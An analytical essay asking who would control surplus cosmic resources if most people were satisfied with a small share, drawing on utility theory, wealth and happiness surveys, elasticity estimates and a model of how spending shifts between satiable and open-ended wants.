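# Who would control surplus resources if most people were content with a small share

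## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Writers on the very long-term future have pointed out that an equal division of wealth need not give people an equal say over how things go. Suppose a future civilization gives every living person an equal claim on the galaxies its spacecraft can reach, where a claim is a recognized right to use resources whether or not anyone has reached them yet. Most people can't think what to do with their share. They want a comfortable home, health, company, and perhaps a very long life, and a single star would supply all of that many times over. Their galaxy is probably billions of light years away, and neither they nor anyone they know will ever see it.

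A few people have plans for distant galaxies. One wants to fill them with happy people, and would fill ten thousand if she could. Another wants to build shrines to himself in as many as he can get. They offer the other owners resources closer to home in exchange for their galaxies, and the others accept. The trades are voluntary, and the sellers keep as much as they had any use for, but almost all the galaxies end up belonging to the few people who wanted more. Whether those galaxies hold happy people or shrines depends on who those few people are.

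### Satiable, open-ended and linear preferences

Economists call the extra value a person gets from one more unit of a resource its marginal utility. It usually falls as people get more. On a cold night, a first blanket helps a great deal, but a sixth adds little. For some wants, marginal utility falls almost to zero, while for others it falls without getting that low, and the argument goes wrong if we treat these cases as the same.

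A satiable preference is one that a limited amount of resources can fully or almost fully satisfy. For example, the value a person gets from x units of resources could be u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/s), where s sets the scale of their needs. With 5s units, they would have more than 99% of the maximum possible value.

An open-ended preference is one for which the value of each additional unit of resources falls slowly or not at all, so its holder keeps wanting more at any level of wealth. The limiting case is a linear preference, u(x) = x, for which the billionth galaxy is worth as much as the first.

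It is easy to slide from "she always wants more" to "her preference is linear", and that is a mistake. Logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln x, has no ceiling, yet its marginal utility is 1/x, which shrinks towards zero. Each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value, so the holder has to double her galaxies again and again to get the same lift. The table shows how far apart the three shapes are for someone who already owns one galaxy. (The satiable row sets s at a tenth of a galaxy, which is absurdly generous. The numbers compare only within a row, since one person's utility has no common unit with another's.)

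| Preference | Value u(x) | Marginal utility | Gain from a second galaxy | Gain from going up to a billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | 1 − e^(−x/s) | (1/s)·e^(−x/s) | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Logarithmic | ln x | 1/x | 0.69 | 20.7 |
| Linear | x | 1 | 1 | about 1,000,000,000 |

The best-known test of these attitudes comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines became smarter than people. Bostrom offers a choice between one galaxy for certain and a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Someone with a linear preference has no reason to favour either, because the expected number of galaxies is the same. Bostrom thinks most people would much rather have the sure galaxy. He adds in a note that most people would even prefer a billionth of the Earth's resources to a one-in-a-billion chance of owning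 all of them.

That seems right, but refusing the gamble is evidence only that marginal utility diminishes, not that it falls to zero. The person in the logarithmic row would also turn down the ticket, because a sure second galaxy is worth 0.69 to her and the ticket is worth about 20 billionths, yet she will never stop wanting more galaxies. The distinction affects who ends up with what, since a sated owner will part with a spare galaxy for almost nothing, while an owner with logarithmic utility will want something in return.

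An open-ended preference for resources can also arise when each individual is easy to satisfy. Bostrom remarks that the cosmos is so large that there is "plenty to go around". *Superintelligence 25*, a discussion post about his book, replies that this is true on some values and false on others. Suppose someone wants to maximize the sum of welfare across individuals. If each individual has diminishing returns to resources, it makes sense for her to create more individuals, and then there is less to go around. She could therefore have a linear preference for more galaxies even if all their inhabitants were easy to satisfy.

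### How much there is to divide

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy beyond Earth that a civilization descended from ours could reach and use. They amount to much less than what telescopes can see, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up and a ship could never reach galaxies past a certain distance, even at nearly the speed of light.

Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies vary. Bostrom wrote of a hundred billion when about seven billion people were alive, or roughly fourteen galaxies each. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, puts the number that a civilization could colonize at about 4 billion, which is half a galaxy for each of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Estimates that use the mass of the Milky Way as the unit are nearer 20 billion, or two and a half per person. Gravity holds the galaxies together in clusters, which are the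 natural units of settlement because galaxies within a cluster can stay in contact for trillions of years, while expansion carries other clusters out of reach.

So the phrase "a galaxy for everyone" may overstate each person's share by a factor of two, but this hardly matters. Common estimates of the number of reachable stars run from 10^18 to 10^20, or between 125 million and 12.5 billion stars per person.

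Bostrom's figure assumes that the universe is as empty as it looks, and it may not be. A commenter in the forum thread *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* points out that other expanding civilizations could limit humanity's expansion long before physics does. The reply is to "divide by 1000 or something", which still leaves 125,000 stars per person at the bottom of the range.

Population growth threatens these estimates more than aliens do. The division above counts only people now alive, but whether there is enough for everyone depends on who is counted as well as on the resources in space. If everyone who will ever live had a claim, or if people could copy digital minds at will and each copy had a claim, the share per head might shrink to very little. The population would have to grow more than a hundred-million-fold before the low estimate fell to one star each, but nothing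 in physics rules that out.

### The argument in steps

With those terms in place the argument is short.

1. **Abundance.** A future civilization will be able to use cosmic resources on a scale far beyond anything people consume today.
2. **Satiability.** Most people's wants are satiable, and a small share of those resources will meet them. Whatever is left is the surplus.
3. **Transfer.** People who don't need their share can sell it or give it away. If nobody owns the resources to begin with, anyone who wants them is free to claim them.
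4. So the surplus goes to people with open-ended preferences.
5. So the character of most of the future depends on what those few people want.

Abundance is an empirical premise about physics and engineering, and satiability is one about psychology. Transfer is an institutional premise, which holds under some legal systems and fails under others. The inference from these premises to step 4 rests on the ordinary economic prediction that goods, in this case galaxies, end up with whoever will give up the most to have them.

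Abundance is the premise that writers on this subject most often assume without argument. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes one route to it, in which AI systems far more capable than people speed up research until self-replicating spacecraft bring astronomical resources within reach. The paper explicitly assumes that such systems will arrive and does not argue that this is likely. The argument needs some route to abundance, but not necessarily this one.

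The argument depends more on satiability, which is also harder to assess. Bostrom writes only that ordinary selfish preferences "appear to be relatively resource-satiable", and he makes two exceptions. The first is that many people care about rank, and no quantity of resources lets everybody rank first. Economists call goods that people value for having more than others positional goods. The second exception concerns goods that money can't yet buy. A billionaire today does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but if minds could run on computers, a thousand times the computing power might give something close to a thousand times the subjective lifespan, at least until computation reached its physical limits. If either exception covers a lot of people, there will be fewer sellers and more buyers than the argument assumes.

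Transfer can fail in simpler ways. A constitution might forbid the sale of claims, keep most galaxies as wilderness, or put the use of all of them to a single vote. It might also let people sell but restrict what buyers may do. Such restrictions matter to step 5 as much as to step 4. Someone who has no use for a galaxy may still care a great deal about what happens in it, and she could sell hers on the condition that nobody suffers there. Step 5 rests on the unstated and false assumption that people have no interest in things they have no use for. Sellers who care enough to set conditions, and can enforce them, keep some influence over the outcome.

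Even in a free market, buyers need owners who are willing to sell. Each owner has a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept, and the argument requires these prices to be low compared with what buyers can offer. Suppose they are, whatever price galaxies sell for, and that 8 billion people have equal claims to 4 billion galaxies. If one person in a thousand has open-ended wants, and everyone else keeps a hundredth of their claim, which is still more than a million stars, and sells the rest, the 8 million people with open-ended wants will hold 99% of everything, or about 495 galaxies each. If only one person in a million has open-ended wants, those 8,000 people will also hold 99%, or about 495,000 galaxies each.

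The total that goes to open-ended wants barely changes when the number of people who have them falls a thousandfold. The outcome depends instead on the mix of aims among those people. In a group of 8,000, a few hundred people with an unusual aim could decide what happens to hundreds of millions of galaxies.

The sums make the argument look stronger than it is in one respect, because they sort people into two types. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, starts from the fact that most people have several wants, some satiable and some not. A person of ordinary means spends nearly everything on herself, because her own needs are pressing. As she grows richer and meets those needs, extra money is worth most to her when spent on whichever want has the most slowly diminishing returns, even if that want was always weak. How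 quickly her spending shifts depends on exactly how the returns to each want diminish. With enough wealth, she could spend almost her whole budget on doing good, even if her preference for it is weak. How the surplus is used therefore depends on conflicts within people as well as between them, and someone who looks satiable today may only be too poor for her open-ended wants to show.

### Where the idea comes from

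The ideas behind this argument seem to have come from discussions of other subjects. Paul Christiano's February 2013 post "Why might the future be good?" compared two reasons for hope. One was that self-interested people would bargain their way to a world that is good to live in. The other was that some people would have altruistic values and use their influence to act on them. Christiano put more trust in the altruists, partly because he expected patient people to gain influence over time. He was asking which motives would shape the long run, which is very close to asking who gets the surplus.

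A year later, Bostrom used satiability to argue that rival developers of advanced AI should share the gains, and a note in his book cites a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman. If a single galaxy gives a person nearly all she could want, a guaranteed small share is better for her than a gamble on owning everything, so there is less reason to race. He recognized that this argument would not persuade a utilitarian, who values a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one. Elsewhere in the book, he imagines reserving the Milky Way for humanity and its descendants and devoting the rest of the accessible universe to producing pleasure. The exception would reduce the pleasure produced by about one part in a hundred billion, and people would still have more than they could use. He offers this as a compromise between morality and self-interest but does not consider what would happen if the galaxies had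 separate owners who could trade.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider who would control the surplus. In their Forethought essay, a majority with common-sense values takes the Milky Way and a minority of utilitarians takes all the other galaxies. Trade leads to this division even if the minority starts out small. They also accept the general conclusion that if people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will go toward satisfying the preferences that diminish most slowly. But they deny that this is good news in itself, because a slowly diminishing preference need not be altruistic. A person might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, more copies of himself in bliss, or larger works of art than his rival has. He might also serve an ideology he has never examined.

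Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, then about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences do. They call this a rough guess and give no data for it. If N is 1,000, altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population, but 99 out of every 100 people with linear preferences still want something else. If every altruist's preferences are linear, the guess also implies that a tenth of all people have linear preferences of some kind, which fits poorly with talk of a "few". Today that would be about 800 million claimants, nearly all of them wanting something other than the general good.

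## Evidence on how much people want

Moorhouse and MacAskill gave no data for their guess, which implies that one person in ten has roughly linear preferences. The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked a closely related question in a survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries across every inhabited continent, published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2022. They were testing the claim, found in most introductory economics textbooks, that human wants are unlimited.

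### The 33-country survey

The researchers asked each person to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", however unrealistic, and to consider how much money they would want in it. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that asking for a figure directly could mislead, because people associate large fortunes with long hours, risky investments or crime, and might name a low figure to avoid those things. The survey therefore offered a choice of eight imaginary lotteries with the same odds of winning. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

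This is a clearer test than Bostrom's galaxy gamble. A person with logarithmic utility would turn down the gamble. Here, though, a bigger prize costs her nothing and carries no extra risk, so she should take the $100 billion. Someone who stops at $10 million acts as if more money would be worth nothing to her or make her life worse.

Most people chose less than the maximum. The share who chose the maximum ranged from 8% to 39% by country, and Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* puts it at under 25% overall. The University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* reports that a majority chose $10 million or less in 86% of the countries, and Bain adds that a majority in India and Russia chose $1 million or less.

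Reynolds (2022) describes the two samples behind these figures in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*. In the first, of about 2,000 people, 32% of Americans and 8% of Chinese participants chose the top prize of $100 billion. In the second, of nearly 6,000 people, the share choosing it ranged from 11% in Russia to 39% in Indonesia. In both samples, choices clustered at $1 million and $10 million, then became less common as the prize grew, with very few people choosing $1 billion, before rising sharply at $100 billion.

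The number of people jumped at the largest amount on the list. If people's appetites varied smoothly, it should have kept falling. Many who chose the largest amount seem to have wanted no limit, though some may have picked it only because it came last, since people are bad at telling very large numbers apart.

Those who chose the maximum tended to be younger and to live in cities, and they put more weight on success, power and independence. Gender, education, class and political ideology made no meaningful difference. The choice was more common in countries where people accept inequality and put the group before the individual, although few people chose it in China, which has both traits. When asked what they would do with the money, people who chose the maximum were more likely than others to mention social problems, but Reynolds notes that most would have spent it on themselves. When they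 ranked their values, they showed no more concern for others than anyone else did. This gives some support to the suspicion that people with open-ended wants are mostly not altruists, but the support is weak because respondents didn't have to act on what they said about an imaginary $100 billion.

The majority's answers are also puzzling, because anyone who chose $10 million could have taken $100 billion, kept $10 million and given the rest to hospitals. Either they didn't think of that or they had some reason not to want it, perhaps a dislike of anyone having so much. The question was about their own ideal life, so it probably measured how much personal comfort they wanted and left out what they might want for the world. The satiability premise is mainly about comfort, but people who have all the comfort they want can still want a galaxy's resources for other purposes.

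Ten million dollars is also a large amount. Giving that much to each of 8 billion people would take $80,000 trillion, several hundred times what the world economy now produces in a year. Wanting that much is modest only compared with the 125 million stars per person at the low end of the estimates.

Some economists replied that Bain and Bongiorno had overlooked contrary evidence from Richard Easterlin. He had used data from 1975 to 1991 from an American survey that asked people which of ten goods, including a second car, travel and a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more goods than they owned. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, analysed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled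 wants on average. Reviewers objected that ten goods can't cover everything a person might want, and Bain answers that nobody raised this objection against Easterlin.

Still, the reviewers have a point. Richer people will have fewer gaps on a fixed list of things that money buys, but they may also want things that aren't on the list. Two broader questions in the same survey avoid this problem. Only about half of the respondents wanted a lot of money, or wanted a job that paid much more than average.

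### Income and happiness

A second body of research looks at how people feel at different incomes rather than asking how much they want. For years its best-known finding was that earning more than about $75,000 a year doesn't make people feel better. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) based that figure on more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans.

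Kahneman and Deaton (2010) measured emotional well-being and life evaluation, which people often confuse. They measured emotional well-being with yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt enjoyment, worry, sadness and so on the day before. For life evaluation, people placed their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible, to 10, the best possible. Emotional well-being rose with income up to around $75,000 and then levelled off, which is the result the study is famous for, but life evaluation kept rising. People earning over $120,000 placed themselves 0.23 of a rung higher than those earning $90,000 to $120,000, while the two groups' positive feelings differed by less than half a percentage point.

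Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, also cast doubt on the emotional plateau. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults through their phones at random moments to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", and collected 1.7 million answers. Well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was practically the same above $80,000 (0.110) as below it (0.109). He suggested that yes-or-no questions had hidden the rise, because someone who already answers yes to feeling happy can't report feeling happier.

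The two sides then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers found the plateau in Killingsworth's data, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Their unhappiness eased as income rose to about $100,000 but hardly changed above that, perhaps because money does little to relieve grief or clinical depression. For people in the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising with log income, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

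These findings concern incomes that are modest by the standards of the surplus argument. Only 1.2% of the 2021 sample earned over $500,000, and Killingsworth had to pool them into one group. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) extended the comparison to two samples of wealthy people, one of 2,129 and one of 49. The wealthy were substantially happier than people earning over $500,000, and the gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle-income and low-income people. *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* (Knowledge at Wharton) reports that low earners averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale and the wealthiest groups close to 6. These scores measure life satisfaction, since nobody had asked the wealthy groups about their moment-to-moment feelings.

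In *The Happiness of Millionaires*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues studied two samples totalling more than four thousand millionaires. Wealthier millionaires were happier than the rest only above $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other, and the differences were modest. Most people in the 33-country survey said they would have enough at roughly that amount, so the wealthy seem to keep gaining a little happiness past the point where others expect to have enough.

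### Why a logarithm has no ceiling

When happiness rises with the logarithm of income, multiplying income by the same factor always brings the same gain in happiness. Killingsworth gives the example of households earning $20,000, $60,000 and $180,000. The difference in happiness between the first and second should equal the difference between the second and third, although the first income gap is $40,000 and the second is $120,000. Each extra dollar adds less happiness, but happiness keeps rising with income and has no ceiling.

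The same curve seems to flatten on an ordinary chart with dollars along the bottom, and Kahneman and Deaton warn that people have often mistaken this for satiation.

But the gains are small. Killingsworth and colleagues found that median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale in households on $250,000 than in those on $15,000. Another five points would take another seventeenfold rise in income, to about $4 million a year. If the trend continued, multiplying a person's income by a billion would add about 37 points. The scale stops at 100, however, so happiness surveys could never show that well-being is unlimited. A curve that levels off at some enormous income would also look like a logarithm over the range that anyone has measured.

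These studies also compare different people at one time, so some of the slope may exist because cheerful people earn more. Happiness also isn't the same as wanting, since someone may want a second yacht that won't make her happier or turn down a promotion that would. But Killingsworth found that the two are connected. Well-being rose with income more than four times as steeply among people who rated the importance of money one standard deviation above the mean as among those who rated it one standard deviation below. An average curve can therefore combine one group that gains a lot from more money with another that gains almost nothing.

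### How fast marginal utility falls

Economists summarize diminishing returns in one number, the elasticity of marginal utility, usually written ρ. It is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility falls when income rises by 1%. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, use the standard formula, in which y is income and u is utility:

u(y) = (y^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ), or ln y when ρ = 1.

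Marginal utility is then y^(−ρ). At ρ = 0 the preference is linear, and at ρ = 1 it is logarithmic.

Researchers can estimate ρ from the risks people take. Suppose someone faces a coin toss that will leave her with an income of either $50,000 or $100,000. If ρ is 0, she values the toss at $75,000, its average. If ρ is 1, she values it at $70,700, and if ρ is 10, at $54,000. Estimates from real choices vary widely. Layard and colleagues mention Metrick's 1995 study of game shows, in which contestants were close to indifferent to risk, and Cohen and Einav's 2005 study of insurance purchases, which estimated ρ at above 10. Explaining why shares pay so much more than safe assets would take a ρ of 30 or more. People's utility functions surely don't differ this much from one setting to another. Risky choices probably also reflect fear, habit and bad estimates of the odds.

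Another method uses data on saving, since people whose marginal utility falls quickly will try hard to keep their spending even from year to year. These estimates vary less, but they assume that last year's consumption doesn't affect how much a person enjoys this year's, which many economists doubt.

Layard and colleagues fitted the curve to reported happiness instead. They used data on people aged 30 to 55 from six surveys, which covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005, and controlled for factors such as education, marriage and employment. The six estimates all fell between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26. The method treats a step from 5 to 6 on a happiness scale as equal to a step from 8 to 9. When they tested for bias from this assumption, the estimate fell only to 1.24.

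Governments sometimes use such numbers to give more weight to a poor household's dollar when they compare the costs and benefits of a policy. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, pooled published estimates for this purpose and noted that much uncertainty remained. An article from the research organization Equitable Growth (2025) sets the weight at 5 for a household on about $14,000 and 0.2 for one on about $140,000. The weight falls 25-fold as income rises tenfold, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1.4.

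Whether ρ is 1 or 1.4 determines whether wants have a ceiling. For any ρ above 1, utility cannot exceed 1/(ρ − 1), however large y becomes. If someone's wealth grows k-fold, the gap between their utility and that ceiling shrinks to k^(1−ρ) of its previous size. The table applies this to a thousandfold rise, treating wealth as if it were income.

| Elasticity | Marginal utility falls to | Share of all possible further gain achieved |
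|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,000 | No ceiling, so no share |
| 1.26 | about 1/6,000 | 83% |
| 1.5 | about 1/32,000 | 97% |
| 2 | 1/1,000,000 | 99.9% |

If the elasticity of marginal utility is 2, someone who becomes a thousand times richer gains almost all the utility she could ever get from more wealth. If it is 1, she gains 6.9 units of utility, and would gain another 6.9 if her wealth grew a thousandfold again.

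If an elasticity of 1.26 held at every level of wealth, most people would be satiable in the sense the argument needs, though only after becoming very rich. But there is little reason to trust the figure at every level. The range from $14,000 to $140,000 covers about 85% of American households, and Equitable Growth says academics know little about marginal utility outside it. The elasticity could also fall as people grow richer and spend more on their open-ended wants.

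### Keynes's forecast

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, provided there were no major wars and no great rise in population. He expected the struggle for subsistence to end. People would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, and their main problem would be how to fill their leisure.

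Keynes was about right on growth, despite a major war and a large rise in population. Output per person in the United States and Britain is now within the range he predicted. He was wrong to expect a fifteen-hour week, since full-time workers in rich countries still commonly work around forty hours. Averaged over all workers, including part-timers, and allowing for holidays, Americans work about 1,800 hours a year and Germans between 1,300 and 1,400, whereas a fifteen-hour week would come to fewer than 800. People did take some of the gain as leisure, through paid holidays, longer education and long retirements, but they took much of it as bigger homes, cars, air travel, medical care and many things that nobody could have bought in 1930.

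People may work more than the fifteen hours a week Keynes forecast for reasons other than insatiable wants. His forecast was about averages, and many households have gained much less than the average. Few employers offer fifteen-hour jobs with career prospects, and some people like their work. Keynes also made an exception for the wish to be better off than one's neighbours, which he thought might have no limit. Economists would now call the things that satisfy this wish positional goods.

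Keynes expected people to ease off at about eight times the average American income of 1930, or roughly $100,000 a year in today's money. The two most popular prizes in the 33-country lottery survey, $1 million and $10 million, fall on either side of that level, since they would yield about $40,000 and $400,000 a year at a 4% return. Yet many people who have reached Keynes's level carry on working and buying. Either people are mistaken about what would satisfy them, or the amount that seems like enough rises as they approach it.

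### Wants in a much richer world

The second possibility is a serious problem for applying these findings to the far future. People described their ideal lives using the goods they know about and today's prices. Someone who already has $10 million can buy very little extra health with another billion, and can't buy an extra century of life. If another billion could buy a thousand healthy years, many of the people who stopped at $10 million would presumably choose more. What people say they want also changes without any new technology. The share of Americans who said they wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, and Bain links this to cuts in public services that left people relying more on their own money. An institution that provided well for everybody might therefore make more people satiable, and heavy advertising might do the opposite.

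Since a very small group of claimants could absorb the surplus, the exact number of people content with a small share mainly affects how concentrated ownership becomes. If a quarter of people have open-ended wants, which is about the survey's overall share, and everyone else sells 99% of their half-galaxy, the 2 billion buyers would end up with only about two galaxies each, four times an equal share. Even at the 8% recorded in China, 640 million buyers would have about six galaxies each.

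These holdings may not be final, because the lottery could not distinguish logarithmic wants from linear ones. People with either kind would take a free $100 billion, but they would behave differently once galaxies had a price, and those with linear wants might buy out the others. The survey also didn't measure weak wants that only great wealth would bring out. Some billionaires give away most of their fortunes, but few of them would probably have mentioned this at twenty if asked how much money they needed for an ideal life.

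## How one person's spending shifts as wealth grows

A simple model can show how fast a person's spending moves from satiable wants to open-ended ones as she grows richer. Take a woman with total wealth W who spends c on herself and a on something whose value to her falls off more slowly, such as relieving suffering, building cathedrals or making copies of herself. She chooses c and a to maximize

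c^(1−η)/(1−η) + k·a^(1−θ)/(1−θ), subject to c + a = W.

This is the standard formula for diminishing returns, written once for each want. The elasticity of marginal utility is η for her own consumption (the happiness studies call it ρ) and θ for the other want. Because θ is smaller than η, returns diminish more slowly for the other want. k sets the strength of the other want, which can be extremely weak.

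### The flatter want takes over

She does best when the last dollar is worth the same to her on either side, since otherwise she could gain by moving a dollar across. Her marginal utility is c^(−η) from spending on herself and k·a^(−θ) from spending on the other want, so at the optimum

c^(−η) = k·a^(−θ), or equivalently a = k^(1/θ)·c^(η/θ).

The exponent η/θ is greater than 1, so a grows faster than c. With η = 2 and θ = 0.5, the exponent is 4, so when she spends 1% more on herself, she spends about 4% more on the flatter want. As she gets richer, the flatter want's share of her budget therefore approaches one. A small k delays this but can't prevent it.

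The table uses k = 0.0001 and measures wealth in units of today's average.

| Wealth | Spent on herself | Spent on the flatter want | Flatter want's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001% |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 478 | 522 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 975 | 9,025 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,160 | 996,840 | 99.7% |

By the time she is a thousand times richer than average, she spends most of her money on the flatter want, although her preferences have stayed the same. Her spending on herself still grows, and in the last row it is 3,160 times what it was in the first.

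When her spending shifts depends heavily on the parameters. She splits her budget evenly when c = k^(−1/(η−θ)), which here happens at a wealth of about 930. If k were a million times smaller, the even split would come at about 9 million. A narrower gap between η and θ delays it far more. Suppose η is 1.26, as Layard and colleagues estimated from happiness surveys, the other want is logarithmic (θ = 1), and k is again 0.0001. The even split then comes at about 5 quadrillion times average wealth, which nobody on Earth will ever have. But the Sun puts out roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so the owner of a single star would have more than 10^23 times the average person's supply. If wealth grew in line with energy, that owner would spend about 97% on the flatter want, even with these parameters.

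When the other want is linear (θ = 0), the shift is abrupt. The condition becomes c^(−η) = k, so with η = 2 her spending on herself stops rising at 100. Until her wealth reaches that level she spends nothing on the other want, and beyond it she spends every extra dollar there. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their Forethought essay that people like this would strike very different bargains at different times. While they are of ordinary means, a deal that gave them a comfortable life would give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they have only the linear want left to bargain over, and a small payment would not win their agreement.

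However, a person will spend nothing on a weaker want if a stronger one also provides constant value per dollar. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* works through a case with three wants. Each person gets 1/(2√x) of value from the next dollar of basic comforts after spending x dollars on them, 0.025 from each dollar spent simulating herself, and five trillionths from each dollar spent on flourishing civilizations. Someone with $10,000 spends $400 on comforts, at which point another dollar of comforts is worth 0.025, and the other $9,600 on simulations. A dictator with $100 trillion would also stop at $400 of comforts and spend the rest on simulations. Neither spends anything on civilizations, though people who agreed to pay for them together might do so.

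### When the shares stay fixed

The result fails if both wants flatten at the same rate. Suppose she maximizes ln c + k·ln a. The condition is then 1/c = k/a, so a is always k times c, and the other want's share of her budget is k/(1 + k) whatever her wealth. Someone who gives away 2% of her income would still give away 2% if she owned a galaxy. The share is constant whenever η and θ are equal, though its size depends on their common value as well as on k.

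Forethought thinks fixed shares describe how people typically behave now, because people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely give a larger share of their income. Logarithmic utility would explain this. If a charity becomes m times as effective, the value of giving an amount a rises from ln a to ln(m·a), which equals ln a + ln m. The added ln m is the same however much a donor gives, so she has no reason to change the amount. If θ were 0.5, a charity 100 times as effective would affect her choice as much as a tenfold rise in k, and she ought to give much more. People may also fail to respond because they don't believe the claims or because they give out of habit, so their behaviour is only weak evidence about θ.

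Bargaining within a person can also produce fixed shares. Suppose she contains two parties, one that cares only about her own projects and one that cares only about goals she shares with others. They choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. If the two parties' utility functions have the same form, each gets a constant share of the budget. If one party's utility is logarithmic and the other's is linear, the linear party's share grows with wealth, but slowly. For example, if the selfish party's utility is ln(1 + x), where x is the amount it spends, and the two parties have equal weight, the linear party gets 84% of a budget of 1,000 and 92% of a budget of a million. With the larger budget, the selfish party still spends about 81,000, whereas the quasilinear woman would have stopped at 100.

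### Why wants about the whole universe may be nearly linear

The happiness studies are evidence about η but not about θ. Forethought gives two theoretical reasons to expect a low θ when someone cares about how much good there is in the universe.

One argument that value increases linearly with population comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A view is separable if the value of doing good here doesn't depend on how much good there is in distant galaxies or was in the distant past. Suppose n equally happy people have value V(n), and N is the number of people who exist anyway. Founding a colony of a million then adds V(N + 1,000,000) − V(N). If V curves like a square root, this gain depends on N, so the founder can't know the colony's value without counting everyone in distant galaxies. The gain is independent of N for colonies of every size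 only if V is a straight line. Forethought cites *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory*, by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, for the general result, which also needs some standard technical axioms.

Some people will reject separability, such as those who think a thousandth copy of the same civilization adds less than the first, or those who care about average welfare. Separability is also a claim about what is good, so someone can believe that a second galaxy of happy people is as good as the first without feeling much urge to pay for it.

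The other argument works even for people who reject separability. Suppose the value of the universe is a concave function V of the total good in it, so that each additional unit of good adds less value than the last. If one person adds an amount a to the total B that would exist without her, the value rises by V(B + a) − V(B). When a is small compared with B, this is close to V′(B)·a, because a short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose V is logarithmic and 8 billion people each do the same amount of good with half a galaxy. As one of them uses up her half-galaxy, the marginal value of the good she does falls by only about one part in 8 billion. So although her preferences about the universe are logarithmic, her preferences about her own share of it are linear for practical purposes.

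The straight-line approximation gets worse as one person's share of the total grows. A buyer with one eight-thousandth of everything is still on a nearly straight part of the curve, but someone who owned all the reachable galaxies might not be. Forethought replies that the universe plausibly contains far more good than anyone could affect, so even that owner's part of the curve would be short and nearly straight.

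A straight line can also have a very gentle slope. If V is logarithmic, V′(B) is 1/B, so when B is 8 billion times larger, each unit of good she does is worth 8 billion times less to her. With η = 2, she would then spend about 89,000 times as much on herself before spending anything on the universe. The argument therefore makes θ close to zero, but it may also make k very small.

It also covers only people who care about the total, whoever produces it. Many donors seem to want to have done some good themselves. They care about their own contribution, which starts at zero, so the first amounts they give matter more to them than later ones, as a first blanket matters more than a second. In the internal bargain described above, the party with shared goals cares about the person's own spending in the same way.

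### What the rich give away

Billionaires' spending is the closest thing to a test of whether most people have a flat altruistic want. If they did, with numbers close to those in the first table, someone with 100,000 times average wealth would spend about 98% of it on other people.

Billionaires give away far less each year than their wealth could earn. In a Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at an assumed 5% return. Annual giving was roughly $50 billion, or about 6% of that return. Newer estimates of their wealth differ. Forbes counts 3,428 billionaires with a combined $20.1 trillion in its 2026 list, while the data firm Altrata counts 3,795 with $15.1 trillion in 2025. If they still gave $50 billion a year, that would be 5% of the return on the Forbes total or 6.6% of the return on Altrata's.

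The $50 billion figure is less reliable than it looks. Forethought derives it from an estimate that people with over $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires held about a quarter of that group's wealth, so Forethought attributes about a quarter of the giving to them. This assumes that billionaires give away the same proportion of their wealth as the whole group does, so the calculation can't show whether people give a larger share as they go from rich to very rich. Total billionaire wealth also cancels out, which makes the 6% the giving rate of the whole group. According to NonProfit PRO's *Ultra High Net Worth Donors Hit Record High, Expanding Major-Gift Prospects*, the group had $63.8 trillion in 2025. The 2022 gifts come to 6% of a 5% return on that, and the true figure is higher if giving has grown since.

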